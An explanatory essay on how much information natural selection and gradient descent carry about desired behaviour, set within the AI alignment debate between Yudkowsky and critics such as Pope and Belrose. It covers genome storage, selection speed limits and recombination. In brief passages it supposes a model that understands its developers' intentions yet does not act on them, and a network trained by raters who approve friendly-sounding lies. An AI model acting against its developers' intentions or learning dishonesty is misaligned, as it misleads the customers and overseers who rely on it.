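# How much information natural selection and gradient descent carry about desired behaviour

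## Selection, backpropagation and the argument from their difference

Natural selection and gradient descent both produce complicated behaviour that nobody wrote out in advance. In natural selection, the genes of organisms that leave more offspring become more common. Gradient descent is the standard method for training artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It repeatedly measures the error in a network's output and changes the weights slightly to reduce that error.

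Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, have long treated evolution as a discouraging precedent. Selection favoured only reproduction, yet humans evolved to be a species that uses condoms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rest much of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on this comparison, according to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, a post responding to them. Their opponents reply that selection and gradient descent differ too much for the precedent to hold, mainly because gradient descent carries much more information and carries it more precisely. How much information each process can carry about desired behaviour is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends on the details of how each one works.

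### How selection shapes a brain

Selection requires a population whose members differ in ways that their offspring can inherit. These differences come from random copying errors in DNA (mutations) and, in sexual species, from the reshuffling of the parents' genes. Individuals with some variants leave more surviving offspring, so those variants become more common in the next generation. Each newborn grows a new brain from the genome it inherited.

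The change in shares has a simple formula, which *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a post on the blog Fruit of Preterition, takes as the definition of selection. If a type makes up a share p of the population and has fitness w (roughly, its average number of surviving offspring), its share in the next generation is

q = p × w / w̄

where w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. Suppose one animal in ten carries a gene that raises its fitness from 1 to 1.1. Average fitness is then 1.01, and the carriers' share goes from 10% to 0.11/1.01, or about 10.9%. The formula is exact only for types that copy themselves whole, since sexual reproduction breaks up the combinations, and in any finite population luck moves the shares as well. Still, it shows how little enters the calculation. Each type has one number, its fitness. Nothing in the formula refers to neurons, or to the particular afternoon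 on which a cautious animal kept away from a snake.

A helpful mutation also takes hundreds or thousands of generations to become standard in a population, as Yudkowsky told the blogger Scott Alexander in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*. Later mutations can reliably build on it only after that.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, notes that what animals learn during their lives is lost when they die. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in an AI's abilities.) Apart from culture, through which humans pass on part of their knowledge, only the genome carries information from one generation to the next. Assuming two brain updates a second and twenty years to a generation, Pope estimates that a person's brain changes about 1.2 billion times for each step of selection. The estimate doesn't cover how much information each step adds, and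 the two updates a second are a conservative guess rather than a measurement. But even if the guess were a thousand times too high, the brain would still change more than a million times for each step of selection.

Selection therefore acts on motives indirectly. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that evolution could optimise only the human learning process and its reward circuitry, and could not directly optimise values or thoughts. His example is the taste for ice cream. Ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt tended to reproduce more, so selection favoured circuits that respond to those substances with reward. When a child today eats ice cream, these circuits fire and the child becomes more inclined to seek it out again, even though no gene encodes a preference for ice cream itself.

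### How gradient descent trains a network

Training a network means repeating four steps many times. The network makes a prediction. A formula called the loss turns the prediction's error into a single number. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if only that weight changed slightly. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

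For example, a network with two weights, both equal to 1, and inputs of 2 and 1 predicts 1×2 + 1×1 = 3. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4. Its derivative is −8 for the first weight and −4 for the second, because the first weight multiplies the larger input. Subtracting 0.05 times its derivative from each weight changes the weights to 1.4 and 1.2, which raises the prediction to 4 and lowers the loss to 1. One example has produced a separate correction for each weight, and the weight with twice the influence on the error received twice the correction. This is an instance of credit assignment, which means working out which internal parts of a system caused a result and how each should change.

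Someone breeding two-weight networks would instead have to make copies with random changes, score them all, and keep the ones that did better, without computing what either weight contributed to the score.

Large networks have billions of weights in many layers, and backpropagation obtains all the derivatives in one backward pass by repeatedly applying the chain rule. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, describes the result in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) as the direction of change that most improves the network's performance on any criterion its developers specify. This is right for very small steps, but the best direction changes as the weights move, so the computer has to keep recalculating it. Specifying a criterion can also be difficult, because somebody has to turn what they want into a number that a computer can work with.

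### Bits, surprisal and entropy

A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true, such as whether a fair coin landed heads or tails.

When outcomes are not equally likely, rare ones are more informative than common ones. The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is −log2 p bits. If one hatchling in ten survives to breed, learning that a particular hatchling survived yields −log2(0.1), or about 3.3 bits, and learning that it died yields only about 0.15 bits.

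Entropy is the average surprisal over all possible outcomes, and hence the most information an observation can be expected to provide. For the hatchling it is 0.1×3.32 + 0.9×0.15, or about 0.47 bits. An observation with two possible outcomes has an entropy of at most one bit, reached only when the outcomes are equally likely.

These measures apply to both processes. The usual loss for a language model is a surprisal. If the model gave a probability of one in four to the word that came next, the loss on that word is two bits. Programmers mostly use natural logarithms and count in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. *Selection As Noisy Channel* points out that the formula for how selection changes shares is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The population before selection corresponds to the prior belief, relative fitness to the evidence, and the population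 afterwards to the revised belief. So a population literally gains information about its environment.

One theorem limits what either process can do with its information. The data processing inequality states that processing a message cannot add information about the message's source. More exactly, suppose that Y depends on X, and that Z depends on Y alone, perhaps with some random noise thrown in. Then

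I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Imagine an examiner who marks an essay "pass" or "fail", and a clerk who writes the candidate a two-page letter from the mark alone. The letter is much longer than the mark. It holds no more information about the essay.

The inequality holds however large the gradient is. Suppose a judge gives a network's answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the computer derives a gradient from the verdict. If the weights, the question and the answer are already fixed, only two gradients are possible, one for each verdict. The gradient may consist of a billion numbers, but it conveys at most one bit about what the judge wants.

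For selection, the body relates to the genome much as the clerk's letter relates to the mark. An embryo's development, however intricate, cannot add information about the ancestral environments that shaped the genome. But the theorem applies only when Z depends on Y alone, and a growing brain also takes in sights and sounds. An adult can therefore hold far more information than the genes that wired the brain, as Yudkowsky also observes.

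### The argument and its opponents

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument from the difference between the two processes runs as follows.

1. Selection adds very little information to a genome in each generation.
2. A genome is far too small to list the connections of a brain, so selection can shape behaviour only indirectly, through learning rules and innate rewards.
3. Backpropagation computes a correction for every parameter of a network from every training example.
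4. Therefore developers can shape the values of an AI, meaning what it is motivated to bring about, much more precisely than selection could shape the values of animals.

Pope and Belrose both advocate this argument. Pope holds that gradient descent, unlike evolution, optimises values and thinking directly. Belrose's version, which she calls the white box argument, is that developers can read and rewrite every weight in a network, whereas parents and dog trainers have to influence a brain from outside. More recently, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* restated the third premise, that gradient descent "optimizes each weight over each training example", while a breeder must wait for a lucky mutation. The post concedes that a model can understand its developers' intentions perfectly and still not act on them.

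Yudkowsky accepts the first two premises, and has supplied figures for both, but rejects the conclusion. His older essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argued that a mammalian gene pool can acquire at most one bit per generation. He also told Alexander that the genetic instructions for wiring a brain of 100 trillion synapses take up about 7.5 megabytes, a figure that rests on his own guesses about how much of the genome matters. On his account, human decency grew out of the peculiar history of that narrow process, which had to build everything from existing parts. He thinks gradient descent on a vastly larger network will not retrace that history, and he sees its wider channel as one more reason to expect something unlike a human.

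Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's innate drives, objects on other grounds. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he grants that one can run gradient descent on a language model but not on a mouse's brain. He denies that this alone is a reason for optimism or pessimism, and he criticises Pope and Belrose for assuming that future AI will learn much as current language models do.

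There is also some tension within the optimistic case. Belrose observes that the human reward system reliably produces empathy for friends and parental instincts, using signals simple enough to fit in a genome. She takes this as evidence that simple reward functions could align an AI. That may be right, but if a few crude signals can produce dependable motives, then the narrow genetic channel did not prevent evolution from producing them, and the first two premises explain less than they seemed to. One can still argue that whatever works with little information should work better with more, but this is weaker than the claim that precise values were out of evolution's reach, and it assumes that the extra information is of the right kind.

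### Four quantities behind the word "bandwidth"

It is tempting to say that gradient descent simply has more bandwidth than selection. The word runs together four things that can vary separately.

Storage capacity is the number of bits a genome or a set of weights can hold. Throughput is the number of bits selection or gradient descent adds per step, where a step may be a generation, a training example or an episode of behaviour. Resolution of credit is how finely the process can adjust separate internal parts in response to a result. Relevance is how much of the transmitted information concerns the desired behaviour.

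Natural selection has coarse resolution because an animal's success or failure affects all its genes at once, and only generations of sexual reshuffling separate the useful genes from their neighbours. Its relevance to any particular motive is also low. According to *Selection As Noisy Channel*, selection mostly removes harmful mutations, and what remains has to serve livers and immune systems as well as brains. Selective breeding shows that relevance can rise while the genetic mechanism stays the same. A dog breeder works with the same sort of genome and the same random mutations as nature does, but he decides which animals reproduce and can choose the ones that do not bite.

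For an artificial case, take a firm that owns a network with a billion weights of 16 bits each and wants it to be honest with customers. After every conversation a rater presses "approve" or "reject", and a training method turns the verdict into a change in every weight. The storage capacity is 16 billion bits, or two gigabytes. The resolution of credit is very fine, since each weight gets its own correction. Throughput, however, is tiny. A verdict yields at most one bit, and if raters approve nine conversations in ten it yields 0.47 bits on average, the same as news of the hatchling. Ten thousand conversations supply fewer than 600 bytes of instruction about which answers the firm prefers. (The customers' questions contain information as well, but it concerns what customers ask.)

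Suppose the raters cannot recognise a lie and approve whatever sounds friendly. Storage capacity, throughput and resolution stay the same, but the signal's relevance to honesty drops to zero. Training the network to predict old weather records instead could raise throughput by a factor of thousands, but the network would still learn nothing about honesty.

The argument's premises deal with throughput, storage capacity and resolution of credit, in that order, but not with whether the information is relevant to the desired behaviour. The conclusion also requires that the training signal contain enough information about the values the developers want, and that fine control over weights amount to fine control over motives. Pope and Belrose have reasons for believing both, but neither follows from the number of parameters that a gradient reaches.

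## How much a genome can hold about a brain

The argument's second premise starts from the claim that a genome is far too small to list a brain's connections. This claim is about storage capacity, so simple arithmetic is enough to test most of it.

### From three billion base pairs to 7.5 megabytes

The human genome is a string of about 3 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, and specifying one letter out of four takes log2 4 = 2 bits. That gives 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Most cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are so alike that the second adds little.)

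Much of this capacity probably goes unused. To find the part that matters, biologists usually compare species. Where mutations would harm their carriers, selection removes them, so the DNA stays much the same for tens of millions of years, while changes accumulate elsewhere. DNA that selection has kept stable in this way is called constrained. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, put the constrained share at 8.2%. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reports at least 11.6%, or 332 million bases, from a comparison of 240 mammals. At two bits each, these bases would hold 83 megabytes. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, report that estimates of this kind range from 3% to 15%, which is roughly 22 to 112 megabytes.

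Other methods give much higher figures. The ENCODE project, which mapped biochemical activity along the genome, counted 80% of it as functional. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* combined 22 kinds of evidence and estimated 33.3%. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues point out that the ENCODE figure is hard to reconcile with how much of the genome, half to two-thirds, consists of inactivated transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that once copied themselves from place to place. Constraint is the better measure here anyway, because selection preserves no information in a stretch of DNA that mutations can alter freely, even if that stretch is biochemically active.

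Yudkowsky's estimate starts from the same 750 megabytes. He supposes that 90% of the genome is junk, which leaves 75 megabytes, and that a tenth of the remainder wires the brain, which leaves 7.5 megabytes. The 90% is a round number, but it falls within the range that comparisons between species support. The tenth is a guess, and probably no one could replace it with a measurement. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, stress that an embryo reuses the same regulatory proteins in different tissues, and that most genetic variants affect several traits. A gene that helps shape both the heart and the brain can't be assigned to either one alone. Counting every gene that influences the brain could give far more than a tenth of the functional genome, and counting only those that influence nothing else could give less.

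The premise doesn't depend on the guess. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Recording one bit about each would take 12.5 terabytes, which is 1.7 million times Yudkowsky's figure and almost 17,000 times the size of the whole genome, including junk DNA. That doesn't include which neurons each synapse joins. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a list including those connections would take about 260 terabytes for the cortex alone.

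The genome of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, by contrast, is large enough to list the worm's neural wiring outright, though this does not show that it does. The genome has about 100 million base pairs, or 2×10^8 bits, and the nervous system has 302 neurons. A table with a row and a column for every neuron has 302², or about 9×10^4, entries. One bit per entry is enough to record whether each connection exists, and even with eight bits per entry to record the connection's strength, the table takes about 730,000 bits, less than 0.4% of the genome.

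The two species differ so much because the list of possible connections grows much faster than the number of neurons. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, notes that describing a fully connected network of N neurons takes N + N² numbers, one for each neuron and one for each possible connection. The human genome is about thirty times the size of the worm's, but the human cortex has some 10 billion neurons, over thirty million times as many as the worm. Real cortex is sparsely connected, which shortens the list a great deal, yet Shuvaev and colleagues still find it five to six orders of magnitude too long for the genome. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

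### Wiring by rule

A genome that cannot list connections can still specify rules for making them. A simple example is "connect to your four nearest neighbours". This rule produces 180 connections on a flat sheet of 10 by 10 neurons, and it does not have to be any longer to produce 1,998,000 on a sheet of 1,000 by 1,000.

Rules can also refer to labels. If each neuron in the sheet is black or white, the rule "connect only to neighbours of the opposite colour" produces a less regular pattern and takes little extra information to specify. Growing nerve fibres similarly follow molecules on the surfaces of other cells, so a cell's type can serve as its label. A genome can save more space by specifying one module and repeating it, as in the columns of the cortex.

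A genome of k bits can take at most 2^k forms, so it can specify at most 2^k sets of rules for wiring a brain. The human genome holds about 6×10^9 bits, while a list of the cortex's connections takes at least 10^15. Almost all conceivable wiring diagrams therefore have no description short enough to inherit, and evolution could only produce brains from the tiny fraction that can be compressed enough to fit in the genome.

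That remainder evidently includes brains with particular skills. Zador cites closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different length and complexity. Pups fostered by mothers of the other species grow up to dig the burrows of their biological parents, so the layout of the tunnels must have come through the genome. It is less clear what sort of rule could do this. A rule for making grids or repeated columns does not specify the layout of a tunnel, or the smell of a fox, which rats fear without learning to.

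### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Shuvaev and colleagues studied the problem using two artificial networks. A large network performs a task, such as reading handwritten digits, and a small one represents the genome. The small network takes only the labels of two neurons in the large network as input, and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons generates the large network's weights.

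For the digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters. Each neuron's label consisted of ten binary digits, and the labels for the image's pixels encoded their positions, so that neighbouring pixels had similar labels and the small network could find rules that depended on place. The experimenters then repeated a cycle 500 times:

1. Train the large network briefly on the task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's new weights.
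3. Use the small network's output as the large network's starting weights for the next round.

They describe the aim as minimising

J = E0(G) + λH(G)

where G is the artificial genome, E0 is the large network's error before it has learned anything, H is the amount of information in the genome, and λ sets how much extra error is worth accepting for a smaller genome. In practice they fixed the size of the small network and reduced the error as far as they could.

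| Task | Parameters in large network | Compression | Performance before learning | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% |
| Photographs in ten classes | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% |
| Photographs in ten classes | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% correct | 89% |
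| BeamRider, a video game | about 3.3 million | 492-fold | close to the trained score | – |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | close to the trained score | – |

An untrained network gets 10% of the digits or photographs right. In BeamRider, the starting score stayed high up to about 3,500-fold compression. When the experimenters shuffled the digit network's generated weights, its accuracy before learning fell to chance, so the small network had captured how the connection strengths were arranged, not just their overall distribution.

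It is less clear that the compressed rules capture anything general. A network that started with rules for digits learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. But rules from the photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers in street images as much as copying all the original weights did, with 92 times fewer numbers. The benefit came from the early layers, which respond to simple visual features. When only the first layer was transferred, the network reached 50% accuracy in about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for direct copying. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

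After ordinary training, the simulated runner often moved forward by tumbling on its head or sliding on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. The runners that began with compressed weights ran conventionally. When the experimenters raised gravity by half, the compressed version and a full copy of the ordinary weights both started badly, but the compressed version recovered much faster, within several hundred trials. Compression seems to have excluded solutions that depended on quirks of the simulation. This is suggestive, but it comes from one small network, only fivefold compression and four training runs.

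A genome is still too small to list a brain's connections. The second premise infers from this that selection can shape behaviour only through learning rules and innate rewards, but the result here weakens that inference. A compact description directly specified skilled behaviour before the network had learned anything or received any reward. A genome can therefore also shape behaviour through wiring rules, and in principle fairly precisely.

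It is uncertain how far this carries over to animals. Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks by gradient descent, and information from each round of learning passed straight into the artificial genome. They acknowledge that this makes the process Lamarckian, with offspring inheriting what their parents learned, and that real evolution does not work this way. The experiments show that a small genome has room for a skill, but not that blind mutation and selection could put it there, which depends on how fast selection adds information. *Probabilistic skeletons endow brain-like neural networks with innate computing capabilities*, as summarised in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), provides some independent evidence on this. In that work, Stöckl, Lang and Maass used an evolutionary search, without gradients, to set the connection probabilities between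 cell types, and obtained networks with innate motor control.

The compression ratios are also only in the hundreds or thousands, while a human cortex requires at least a hundred thousand. And some compression is easy, since standard methods can delete 90% of a typical network's parameters with little loss. However, the method favours large networks. As Koulakov, Shuvaev and Zador (2021) explain in an earlier version of the paper, N neurons need labels of only log2 N binary digits. Ten billion neurons need 34 digits each, so a genome network for a whole cortex would have only 68 inputs. It could certainly generate a cortex-sized set of weights, but the experiments stop at a few million weights, so they don't show whether a set that large would do anything useful.

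### Evolving a starting point

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, set out to remove the Lamarckian step. They gave each network in a population a set of starting weights, trained it briefly by gradient descent, and then scored it. The best networks became parents. Their offspring inherited their parents' starting weights, with small random changes, but nothing the parents had learned. Learning could influence evolution only by affecting which networks reproduced, which biologists call the Baldwin effect.

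One task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. Gradient descent alone and selection alone both kept it up for the full 1,000 time steps. The combined method failed, lasting 5.3 steps on average against 6.9 for an untrained network. In a second task the networks had to learn facts such as that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations the evolved networks again showed no improvement in score, but they trained much faster, reaching the target in 148 passes through the data compared with 1,597 for a network that had not evolved. Shuvaev and colleagues found almost the reverse with their photographs, where the compressed network started far ahead and then learned no faster than any other.

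The journal eLife published the work in August 2026 as a reviewed preprint, with the editors' verdict beside the paper. They judged the study "useful" and its evidence "incomplete", and thought it unclear how much the models differed from earlier ones. One reviewer wanted a control with repeated short bouts of training and added noise but no selection, because without it nobody can tell how much selection contributed. Another considered the algorithm a rediscovery of one that Song and colleagues described in 2020, and suspected that the results depended heavily on the settings. The networks trained for 100 passes in each generation, and the evolved ones needed 148 to succeed, so slightly longer training might have changed the results.

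A more basic problem for the question of storage, also raised by the first reviewer, is that each offspring inherits the entire set of weights. Without a genomic bottleneck, the experiment shows at most that selection can prepare a network to learn quickly when the genome is as large as the brain.

### Is a genome more like source code?

Another objection is that the arithmetic is correct but matters little, because a genome is more like a program's source code than like stored weights. The script that trains a language model may take up a few kilobytes, while the finished weights fill hundreds of gigabytes. On this view, a genome's size, whether 7.5 megabytes or 750, need not limit the complexity of an adult brain.

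A brain can hold more information about the world than its genome does, and Yudkowsky does not claim otherwise. The data processing inequality rules out only that development by itself adds such information, and a brain also learns from experience. Similarly, a training script can produce weights that hold much more information than the script does, because it trains them on a large body of text, and different text would have produced different weights.

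The size of the genome limits what is innate. If the egg, the laws of physics and the upbringing stay the same, a genome of k bits can select among at most 2^k courses of development. Any purely genetic difference in instinct between two species has to fit within that limit.

Mitchell and Cheney also object to comparing the genome to a program, because a program suggests explicit, ordered instructions that settle every detail in advance. Biologists observe nothing like this, and genetically identical animals turn out differently even in carefully matched surroundings. Mitchell and Cheney think a recipe comes closer, since a recipe need not explain the chemistry of baking. They propose that the genome works like the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a few numbers and then generate similar images from them. Evolution does the compressing over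 many generations, and each embryo does the generating. They offer this as an analogy, and one of their open questions is how evolution assigns credit.

Mitchell and Cheney's account raises the possibility that an embryo gets information from outside its DNA. Protein folding and membrane tension shape much of the body, and the genome does not have to encode them. But they are the same for every species, so they cannot explain why one spider builds a web and another does not. The egg also supplies proteins and chemical marks on the DNA, but they note that the previous generation's genome directed how these were made. Random molecular noise makes each brain different, but the bits it adds are not relevant to any behaviour.

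What an animal learns from experience is the large exception. Zador describes place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Rat pups form a map from these cells the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but each map's content depends on where the animal has been. Similarly, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer looking at faces when they first see them, but have to learn whose face is whose.

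*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reproduces this division of labour on a small scale. Its networks grow from a compact artificial genome and then adjust their connections during use. The grown networks had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones, and the inherited layout mattered more to performance than the later adjustment. The comparison with random networks is shaky because only 65 of them were competent and their weights followed a different distribution.

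If the source-code objection is right about adults, it also affects how we should compare animals with AI systems. Comparing 7.5 megabytes with the weights of a trained network sets what an animal inherits against what a network has learned. The adult brain is a closer counterpart to the trained network. At one bit per synapse, it can hold 12.5 terabytes, about six times as much as a network with a trillion 16-bit weights.

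## How much information selection adds per generation

A genome's storage capacity is useful only once selection has put information in it. The argument's first premise is that selection adds information very slowly, and the usual figure is about one bit per generation.

### Three bits from sixteen offspring

Suppose two parents have 16 offspring, of which two on average survive to breed. Selection keeps one in eight, which adds at most log2 8 = 3 bits of information. For couples with K offspring, the bound is log2(K/2) bits, so four offspring give at most one bit.

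Each generation multiplies a type's share of the population by its relative fitness. In a stable population the average couple leaves two surviving offspring, so if each couple has K offspring, a type's relative fitness is at most K/2. With four offspring per couple, a type that starts as one animal in 1,024 can at most double its share each generation, so it needs at least ten generations to take over. If luck alone decided, its chance of taking over would be one in 1,024, a surprisal of ten bits, which is the information selection supplies if the type takes over in ten generations.

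In 1957, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes for natural selection to replace one gene variant with another in a population. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, converted that number into bits. He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that chance would have produced the same result, and showed that it accumulates in proportion to the fitness a population loses during such replacements. His preferred value for the loss, 0.199, converts to about 0.29 bits per generation. From this he estimated that animals have gained about 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

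Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit of log2(K/2) bits per generation that he first published in 1995. The limit applies to what he calls genetic information in the phenotype (an animal's observable body and behaviour). A species gains one bit when it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, or when the spread of its body weights halves. He argues that the total across all traits cannot grow faster than the limit in the long run, with or without sex. It can grow faster in the short run. For example, if moles had switched off the development of eyes but kept the genes, their descendants could recover a complex organ within a few generations. As an illustration, he allots the brain a tenth of a bit per generation, which yields 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, over 100 million generations. He concedes that his mathematics was not rigorous.

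### Mutation load and the 25-megabyte bound

Selection also has to remove the harmful mutations that copying errors introduce. The resulting loss of fitness is called the mutation load. Haldane analysed it in 1937 and found that a mild mutation reduces a population's fitness as much as a severe one, because each new harmful mutation eventually leads to about one death. A mutation that kills every carrier disappears with one death, while a mutation that kills 1 in 10,000 carriers spreads to about 10,000 animals before it causes a death.

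Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* uses this rule to derive a limit for the whole genome. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 10^8 per generation. If they can lose about half their offspring to selection, which is one bit of selection, and each death removes one mutation, then selection can protect only about 10^8 meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base.

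Yudkowsky then tested the argument with a simulation, which did not give the expected result. Each pair of parents had four children, genes recombined at random, and the fitter half of the children survived. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information selection could support rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate. At mammalian mutation rates, that would allow the entire human genome to be meaningful.

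According to a page on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, the essay's rule is wrong because one death can remove many mutations, even though one mutation may lead to one death. The animals that die tend to carry more mutations than average. If the average newborn carries 10,000 slightly harmful mutations, random recombination makes the number vary between newborns with a standard deviation of about 100. When the half with the most mutations dies, the survivors carry about 80 fewer than the average newborn did. Selection can therefore offset about 80 new mutations per birth, while the essay's rule allowed about one.

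For a mutation rate of u per base, the limit rises from roughly 1/u bases to roughly 1/u². At a rate of 10^-8, 1/u² is 10^16 bases, over three million times the length of the human genome, so mutation no longer limits the total. However, the simulated culling was perfect, while in nature luck kills many animals with good genes. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation but still thought that a rate of around one bit per generation fits the observed pace of evolution, though he had no measurement of that rate.

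### What recombination changes

The physicist and information theorist David MacKay (2002) built a model that contradicts the speed limit. A genome in the model is a string of G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. Every generation, the population doubles and the fitter half survives. The whole population gains up to roughly one bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variation, and on the order of √G bits with recombination.

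The square root comes from the spread among siblings. Suppose that both parents have a fraction f of their sites good, at independent random places. A child inherits the sites that are good in both parents, and for each site that is good in only one parent, it has an even chance of getting the good version. The children's average equals the parents' average, and their fitness varies with a standard deviation of √(f(1−f)G/2). Mutation, by contrast, mostly makes children worse than their parents. Keeping the better half of the children raises the average by a fixed fraction of the spread. Once the parents' own differences are included, MacKay obtains

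gain per generation ≈ 0.62 × √(f(1−f)G)

With 10,000 sites, half of them good, this adds 31 good sites per generation. If the approximation holds throughout, every site is good after about 250 generations.

Counting good sites, as MacKay does, is not quite the same as counting bits. After the first generation, each site has a 50.31% chance of being good, up from 50%, and the 10,000 sites contain only about 0.28 bits of information about which version of each site is better. After 250 generations they contain 10,000 bits, an average of 40 per generation. The √G rate is therefore right as an average over all 250 generations, but not for the first few.

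It also exceeds the speed limit on Worden's own measure. If each site controls one visible trait, like eye colour, and half the population starts with each version, then by that measure the species gains one bit whenever a trait becomes uniform. It therefore again gains 10,000 bits in 250 generations.

The reason is that the simple derivation compares an actual animal with the average, which works for one type that copies itself whole. Extending the bound to thousands of genes that recombine means imagining an ideal animal with every good variant and assuming that it too could leave at most K offspring. In MacKay's model, the good variants together grow in the first generation as if this ideal animal had about 2^89 times the average number of offspring. This is possible because no such animal exists, and the survivors only have to beat the animals actually born that year. MacKay therefore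 traced the disagreement to Worden's assumption that a genotype fixes an animal's chance of having children regardless of its competitors. Worden calls this a red herring.

### Worden's objection to additive fitness

Worden's main objection is that no living thing's fitness is a simple sum of separate contributions. Whether a protein works depends on how its amino acids fold together, and nobody could improve one by changing DNA letters independently. Every enzyme in a chain of chemical reactions has to work, so fitness is at least as complex as a product of many factors, which is zero if any factor is zero.

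In another of his examples, a new sense organ requires 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. It evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. At each stage, about one animal in 16 has the right variant by chance, and the 2% advantage spreads it to half the population in about 130 generations. The ten stages take about 1,300 generations, so selection adds about 0.03 bits per generation. He can't think of a way for sex to speed this up, though he allows that others might find flaws in the argument.

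The total of 1,300 generations assumes that the ten changes spread one after another. If the changes are useful independently, a sexual population can spread all of them at once, since recombination brings together variants that arose in different animals. If each change is useful only after the one before it, they have to spread in sequence, and Worden's arithmetic is about right.

Multiplication alone is less of a problem than he suggests. In MacKay's model the top half survives, so only the ranking matters, and a product of factors ranks animals exactly as the sum of their logarithms does. A factor of zero is an exception, but variants that kill outright vanish quickly and contribute little to the differences among living animals.

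Real interactions between genes, which biologists call epistasis, are a more serious problem. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) demonstrates this with a standard model in which a population starts with a random genome and accepts helpful mutations until no single change would help. If sites do not interact, the population always reaches the best possible genome, which requires changing about three-quarters of the sites. If every site interacts with every other, a genome of 5 million sites gets stuck on a local fitness peak after about 17 helpful mutations, close to where it started, and selection has added almost no information.

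At that point any change to any site would do harm, so counting the sites that selection protects would give 10 million bits for this genome. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, made a similar objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. If selection sets a few bits and chance sets the rest, most of the random bits can still become indispensable, because the working parts come to depend on them. The 83 megabytes of DNA that stay stable across mammals therefore measure how much selection protects, and selection may have chosen much less.

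MacKay tested milder interactions by making fitness depend on whether paired sites differed, so that neither site's value was good on its own. Sexual populations at first did worse than asexual ones because recombination broke up good pairs, but they later overtook them by removing harmful mutations more effectively. Populations without the interactions improved faster, so he inferred that selection favours genomes organised to keep the fitness function simple.

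Living species fall between the extremes. Peck and Waxman note that epistasis is everywhere, but surveys that link traits to gene variants commonly find traits influenced by very many variants, each with a small effect. Adding up the effects of such variants is a reasonable local approximation. The objection is therefore strong when selection must produce a new protein or sense organ, but weak when it only makes a species somewhat more timid or more attached to its young.

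### Selective breeding as a message

Neither model gives a way to tell information that came from selection apart from patterns that arose by luck. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, settles this with a thought experiment. Alice is in prison and can communicate only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies reproduce over many generations, then releases them. Bob catches a single fly, reads its genome and tries to work out her selection rule. The most information she can get to Bob is the most that selection can put into a genome. Bob is allowed only one fly because the information needed to build a fly must be in every fly.

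In his model, Alice has an ideal genome in mind and always breeds from the half of the flies that match it best, while each site mutates with probability u per generation. If she wants a population of identical flies, their genome can have at most about 0.69/u sites. At a mutation rate of 10^-8, that is 69 million sites, not far from Yudkowsky's 100 million. The formula is close to the limit that Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster derived for early life.

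But Alice can store far more information in an enormous genome by biasing each site only slightly. A site that matches her ideal 51% of the time contains about 0.0003 bits, so a billion of them contain about 290,000. With sexual reproduction, the maximum is about 0.11/u² bits. For u = 0.001, that is about 115,000 bits, compared with 690 for the uniform flies. Without sex, the maximum grows only as (log N)/u, where N is the population size, so asexual flies would need infeasibly large populations to match sexual ones.

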